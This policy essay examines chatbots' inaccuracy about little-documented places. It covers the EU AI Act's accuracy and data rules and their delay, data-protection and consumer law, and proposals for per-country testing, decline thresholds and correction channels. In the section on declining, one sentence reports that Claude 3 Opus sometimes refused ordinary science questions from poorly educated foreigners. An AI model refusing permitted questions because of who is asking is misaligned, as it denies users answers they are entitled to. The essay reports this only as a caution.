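The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Three of its requirements for high-risk systems bear on errors about places:

- Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also take into account the geographical setting in which people will use the system.
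- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. (The Act calls developers "providers".)
- Article 13 requires the instructions to include, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use it.

None of these provisions sets a numerical level of accuracy. Recital 74, an explanatory note in the Act, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the best models get less than 30% of Nigerian statistics right, a developer could argue that this is the state of the art and that the Act requires no more. The instructions go to deployers rather than the public, so a benefits applicant might not see them.

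The rules on geography only partly fit errors about places. Suppose an asylum office in Germany uses a model to help judge whether an applicant's account of a district in Chad is credible. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* says that accuracy is particularly important in this field. Officials use the system in Germany, so its geographical setting is arguably Germany, even though the facts concern Chad. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet the geographical requirement if it was trained and tested on data reflecting the setting where people will use it. The applicant would have a better argument under the general rule on representative data, because data with almost nothing on Chad do not suit a system that judges claims about it. Applicants from Chad could also count as a group for which the instructions should report the system's results.

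#### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is on a list that includes decisions about public benefits, credit scores and asylum. The list does not include answering a traveller's question about a bus timetable.

Small differences in use can decide whether a chatbot is high-risk. In the European Commission's example, a chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk because the answers influence the decision. A chatbot that only supplies the officer with existing facts, such as the applicant's age, falls under an exception if the officer reviews them. The exception is reasonable for facts in the applicant's own file. It would be more worrying if it extended to local facts that the model generates from its training, because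 an officer may have no easy way to review those.

General-purpose chatbots could count as high-risk too. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. This reading would bring many more systems under the accuracy rules. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

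#### The delay

The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory bodies were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

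Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An unchanged benefits system could therefore remain exempt from these accuracy duties for nearly four more years.

If a council turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding on benefits, the council takes over the provider's duties. The amending law also clarifies that the original developer must tell the council about known limitations and failure modes. But this duty doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. It also covers only known failures, so a developer that has never measured accuracy by region has nothing to report about it. Without a duty to test, the rule gives developers a slight incentive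 not to measure it.

Another new provision lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in systems that are not high-risk, but states that they have no obligation to look for it. Privacy law is rarely an obstacle to measuring gaps in a system's knowledge of places, because the tests rarely need such data. A question about Nigeria's fertility rate, for example, involves nobody's personal details.

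Since February 2025, developers and deployers have had to take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account how they will use it and on whom. A council could reasonably include the risk of wrong local facts in its training, but the duty does not cover the residents who use its chatbot.

The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. It does little for a nurse in Ibadan who uses a chatbot. She may benefit if a developer improves the same model for European customers, but those improvements would probably concern places in Europe.

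### Data protection, consumer law and standards elsewhere

Data-protection law also has a rule on accuracy, but it doesn't cover facts about places. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors about themselves corrected. Personal data means information relating to an identifiable living person, so a mayor may have a claim if a chatbot gets the mayor's birthday wrong. Nobody has such a claim if it gets the town's population wrong, because the figure isn't about anyone in particular.

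This follows from the purpose of the law, which is to give individuals some control over information about themselves, not to guarantee that people receive true information about the world. A tenant who loses a deposit because a chatbot cited the wrong act has suffered a real loss, but the error was about the act, not the tenant. A false statement that the guesthouse has closed might count as personal data if the owner runs it in their own name, but generally not if a company owns it.

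Consumer law is wider in one way, because it covers what businesses tell customers about any subject. Australian law, for example, forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, whether or not the business intended to mislead. A company that advertised a chatbot as reliable on tenancy law throughout Australia, knowing that it usually got New South Wales wrong, would be taking a legal risk. A case over a single wrong answer from a chatbot with a clear disclaimer would be harder to win.

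Deployers may be more exposed to liability when their chatbot gives information about their own services. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline pointed out that another page on its website had the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known which page to trust. The decision does not bind other courts. Its reasoning would fit a case in which a council's chatbot misstated the council's fees, but would be less helpful to someone who asked a general chatbot about those fees.

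Voluntary standards come closer to addressing the gap. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, advises organisations to measure accuracy on tests that represent the expected conditions of use, and says they may report results separately for different segments of the data. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists false statements presented as fact among the main risks. A developer that follows this advice would have good reason to test by country, but it can ignore the advice without penalty.

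Governments in Africa and Asia have mostly focused on other problems. The African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for more African data and for AI that suits African languages and conditions. It guides governments and places no duties on foreign developers. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations' 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is binding and requires risk management and human oversight for AI in areas such as health care and lending, but it does not target differences in accuracy between places.

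A small country acting alone has little power to demand more of developers. If Tuvalu required them to prove that their models are accurate about Tuvalu, many might stop offering the models there. Pacific states acting together, or the African Union on behalf of its members, would be harder to ignore. They could start by requiring accuracy results for their countries before a ministry signs a contract for a model.

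### Testing in the places served

The most basic duty is to test a system on the places where people will use it or that they will ask about. Developers should do this for general models. Deployers should do it for their own uses, because a developer can't foresee that a charity in Malawi will use its model to answer questions about land permits.

Large developers can afford to test their models country by country. If a local researcher earns $40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to write and check a question, each question costs $10. A set of 385 questions for each of 195 countries would then cost about $750,000, and each run of the test would add less than $4,000 at 5 cents an answer. Many of the questions would last for years, though someone would have to update figures that change. Developers would presumably pass the cost on to all their customers, which seems fairer than charging users in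 the countries where the models are weak.

The expense matters more to small deployers. A charity that works in one country would pay about $4,000, and one that works in a single district may find too few published facts to write 385 questions. Even 50 questions about the land office's most common procedures would reveal a chatbot that is wrong most of the time. Funders or governments could pay for shared question sets so that charities don't each have to write their own.

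Testing by country makes small improvements harder to detect. The update described earlier cuts errors from 10% to 5% for well-documented places and from 20% to 18% for little-documented ones. To have an even chance of showing a statistically significant fall, a test would need about 210 questions per version for the well-documented places and about 3,000 for the others. Both numbers would be lower if the two versions answered the same questions. A developer that judges its engineers by small tests will therefore see clearer results from work on well-documented places. Pooling questions from many little-documented countries would reduce this problem but hide differences between them.

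#### When nobody has reliable answers to test against

The objection about missing reference data is harder to answer, because a developer can't grade a model's answer about a town's water charges if nobody has published them. Leaving such questions out of a test probably makes models look more accurate than they are.

Developers can check a model's accuracy about these places in several ways. They can pay residents to collect a sample of facts in person, such as the current fees at 50 land offices. They can check whether the documents a model cites support its answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They can also ask about made-up places and institutions to see whether the model invents details. None of these checks gives a complete accuracy score, so developers should state which kinds of question they couldn't test. They should also be more careful with districts where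 nobody can check the model's answers.

### Publishing the results

In their recent system cards, the large developers report factual accuracy mostly as averages. Publishing results by country would let a health ministry in Nigeria choose the model that is most accurate about Nigeria, and would take little extra work once the tests exist. For each country, developers should report how many questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

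The main drawback of publishing scores is the harm to the developer's reputation. A company that publishes a score of 28% for Nigeria looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's model is less accurate. This gives developers a reason not to publish voluntarily, so a common rule or an independent tester would work better. Developers may also train their models to do well on published questions, so testers should publish results and a few sample questions but keep most of the set private.

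Poor scores could put people off using a chatbot even for questions it answers well. Reporting results by subject as well as by country would reduce this risk.

### Setting when to decline, place by place

A developer could correct for overconfidence by having a model decline to answer more readily when it is likely to be wrong about a place. Of the two invented countries used earlier, if answers that the model rates as 90% certain are right 90% of the time for Verda but only 70% of the time for Tolma, using the same confidence threshold for both gives Tolmans less protection from errors. To get the same accuracy for both, the developer would have to require higher stated confidence for Tolma.

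The true accuracy required need not be the same everywhere. In the earlier example, a correct answer is worth $10, acting on a false one costs $20, and only Verdans can fall back on an official website. The chatbot should then answer a Verdan only if it is at least 81% likely to be right, but a Tolman if it is at least 55% likely.

The right rule for answering questions about a little-documented place may be more permissive, as long as the chatbot makes its uncertainty clear. But this easily reverses when errors cost more. If acting on a false answer cost a Tolman $100, the chatbot would need to be about 86% likely to be right before answering. A sensible policy would therefore depend on the type of question as well as the place, and be strict about medicines and legal deadlines.

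When a chatbot declines to answer, users lose some correct answers and the offices it refers them to get more enquiries. A developer that makes its model decline often about Tolma should at least ask the Tolman land office whether it can handle the extra enquiries. How often the model declines should also depend on the place in the question, not on where the user lives or how well they write. Otherwise the model could refuse to answer ordinary science questions from poorly educated foreigners, as Claude 3 Opus sometimes did.

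### Letting people correct errors

Residents and local offices often know an answer is wrong but have no effective way to correct it. A correction channel would let them report the error with evidence, such as a photograph of a fee notice. The developer would check the evidence and add the correct fact to a collection the chatbot searches before it answers. This is more reliable than further training, which rarely gets a model to retain facts about obscure subjects.

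People can report only errors they know about, and the guesthouse owner may never hear of this one. Developers could let business owners and heads of public offices see the answers the chatbot currently gives about their business or office. Answers vary from one conversation to the next, so this would catch a persistent error more easily than an occasional one.

A correction channel that accepts every submission would be easy to abuse. A guesthouse owner could falsely report that a competitor has closed, and a government could submit a false correction to an accurate account of a massacre. Developers would need reviewers who read the local language and understand the local politics, and they should publish a record of the corrections that governments request. This costs more than adding a "report" button, and developers should pay for it because residents already do unpaid work finding errors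 and collecting evidence. Errors about a town with no active volunteers may still go uncorrected, just as the town may have no Wikipedia article, so a correction channel can't replace testing.

### Withholding a use

If a system is too unreliable for a particular use in a particular place, the developer or deployer should not offer it for that use there. For example, a company could stop its legal assistant from citing tenancy law in New South Wales but still let it answer questions about national employment law, on which the models that Curran and colleagues tested made far fewer errors.

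The objection to withholding a chatbot for some uses is that people lose access, and those with no lawyer or library lose the most. This objection is strong when the chatbot does more good than harm, which can be true even when it is wrong 15% of the time. It is much weaker for uses such as recalling Nigerian health statistics without looking them up, where even the best models usually fail. Even then, referring people to the survey report is better than just refusing. Developers should compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use, and should be more willing to withhold a use when errors would harm people other than the user, as when an aid agency relies on a chatbot to plan vaccinations.

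Developers can also withhold a service to save money. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools when told to desegregate them. The city treated everybody the same and still denied Black residents what they had asked for. A developer that permanently withdraws a service from Chad because improving it would cost too much does something similar to people there, though without the same motive. It loses few customers and has little reason to return.

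They contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The suspension put pressure on the state to extend the right. They suggest that developers could likewise hold back or weaken a model for the groups it serves best until it works acceptably for everyone. Since those groups often include the most valuable customers, the company deploying the model would have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

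Delaying the launch of a general chatbot until it meets a minimum standard for every place would be hard to justify. Hundreds of millions of people would go without useful answers while engineers collected data on places that most users never ask about, and a rival with lower standards might take the customers. A delay makes more sense for a specialised product that claims to cover many places. A company that sells a tool for planning vaccine deliveries across 30 countries could reasonably delay the launch everywhere until the tool meets a minimum standard in all 30. If the company launches in the easiest 20 first, it should publish the score the tool has to reach in each of the other ten and the date of the next test, so that their health ministries know the company still plans to launch there.
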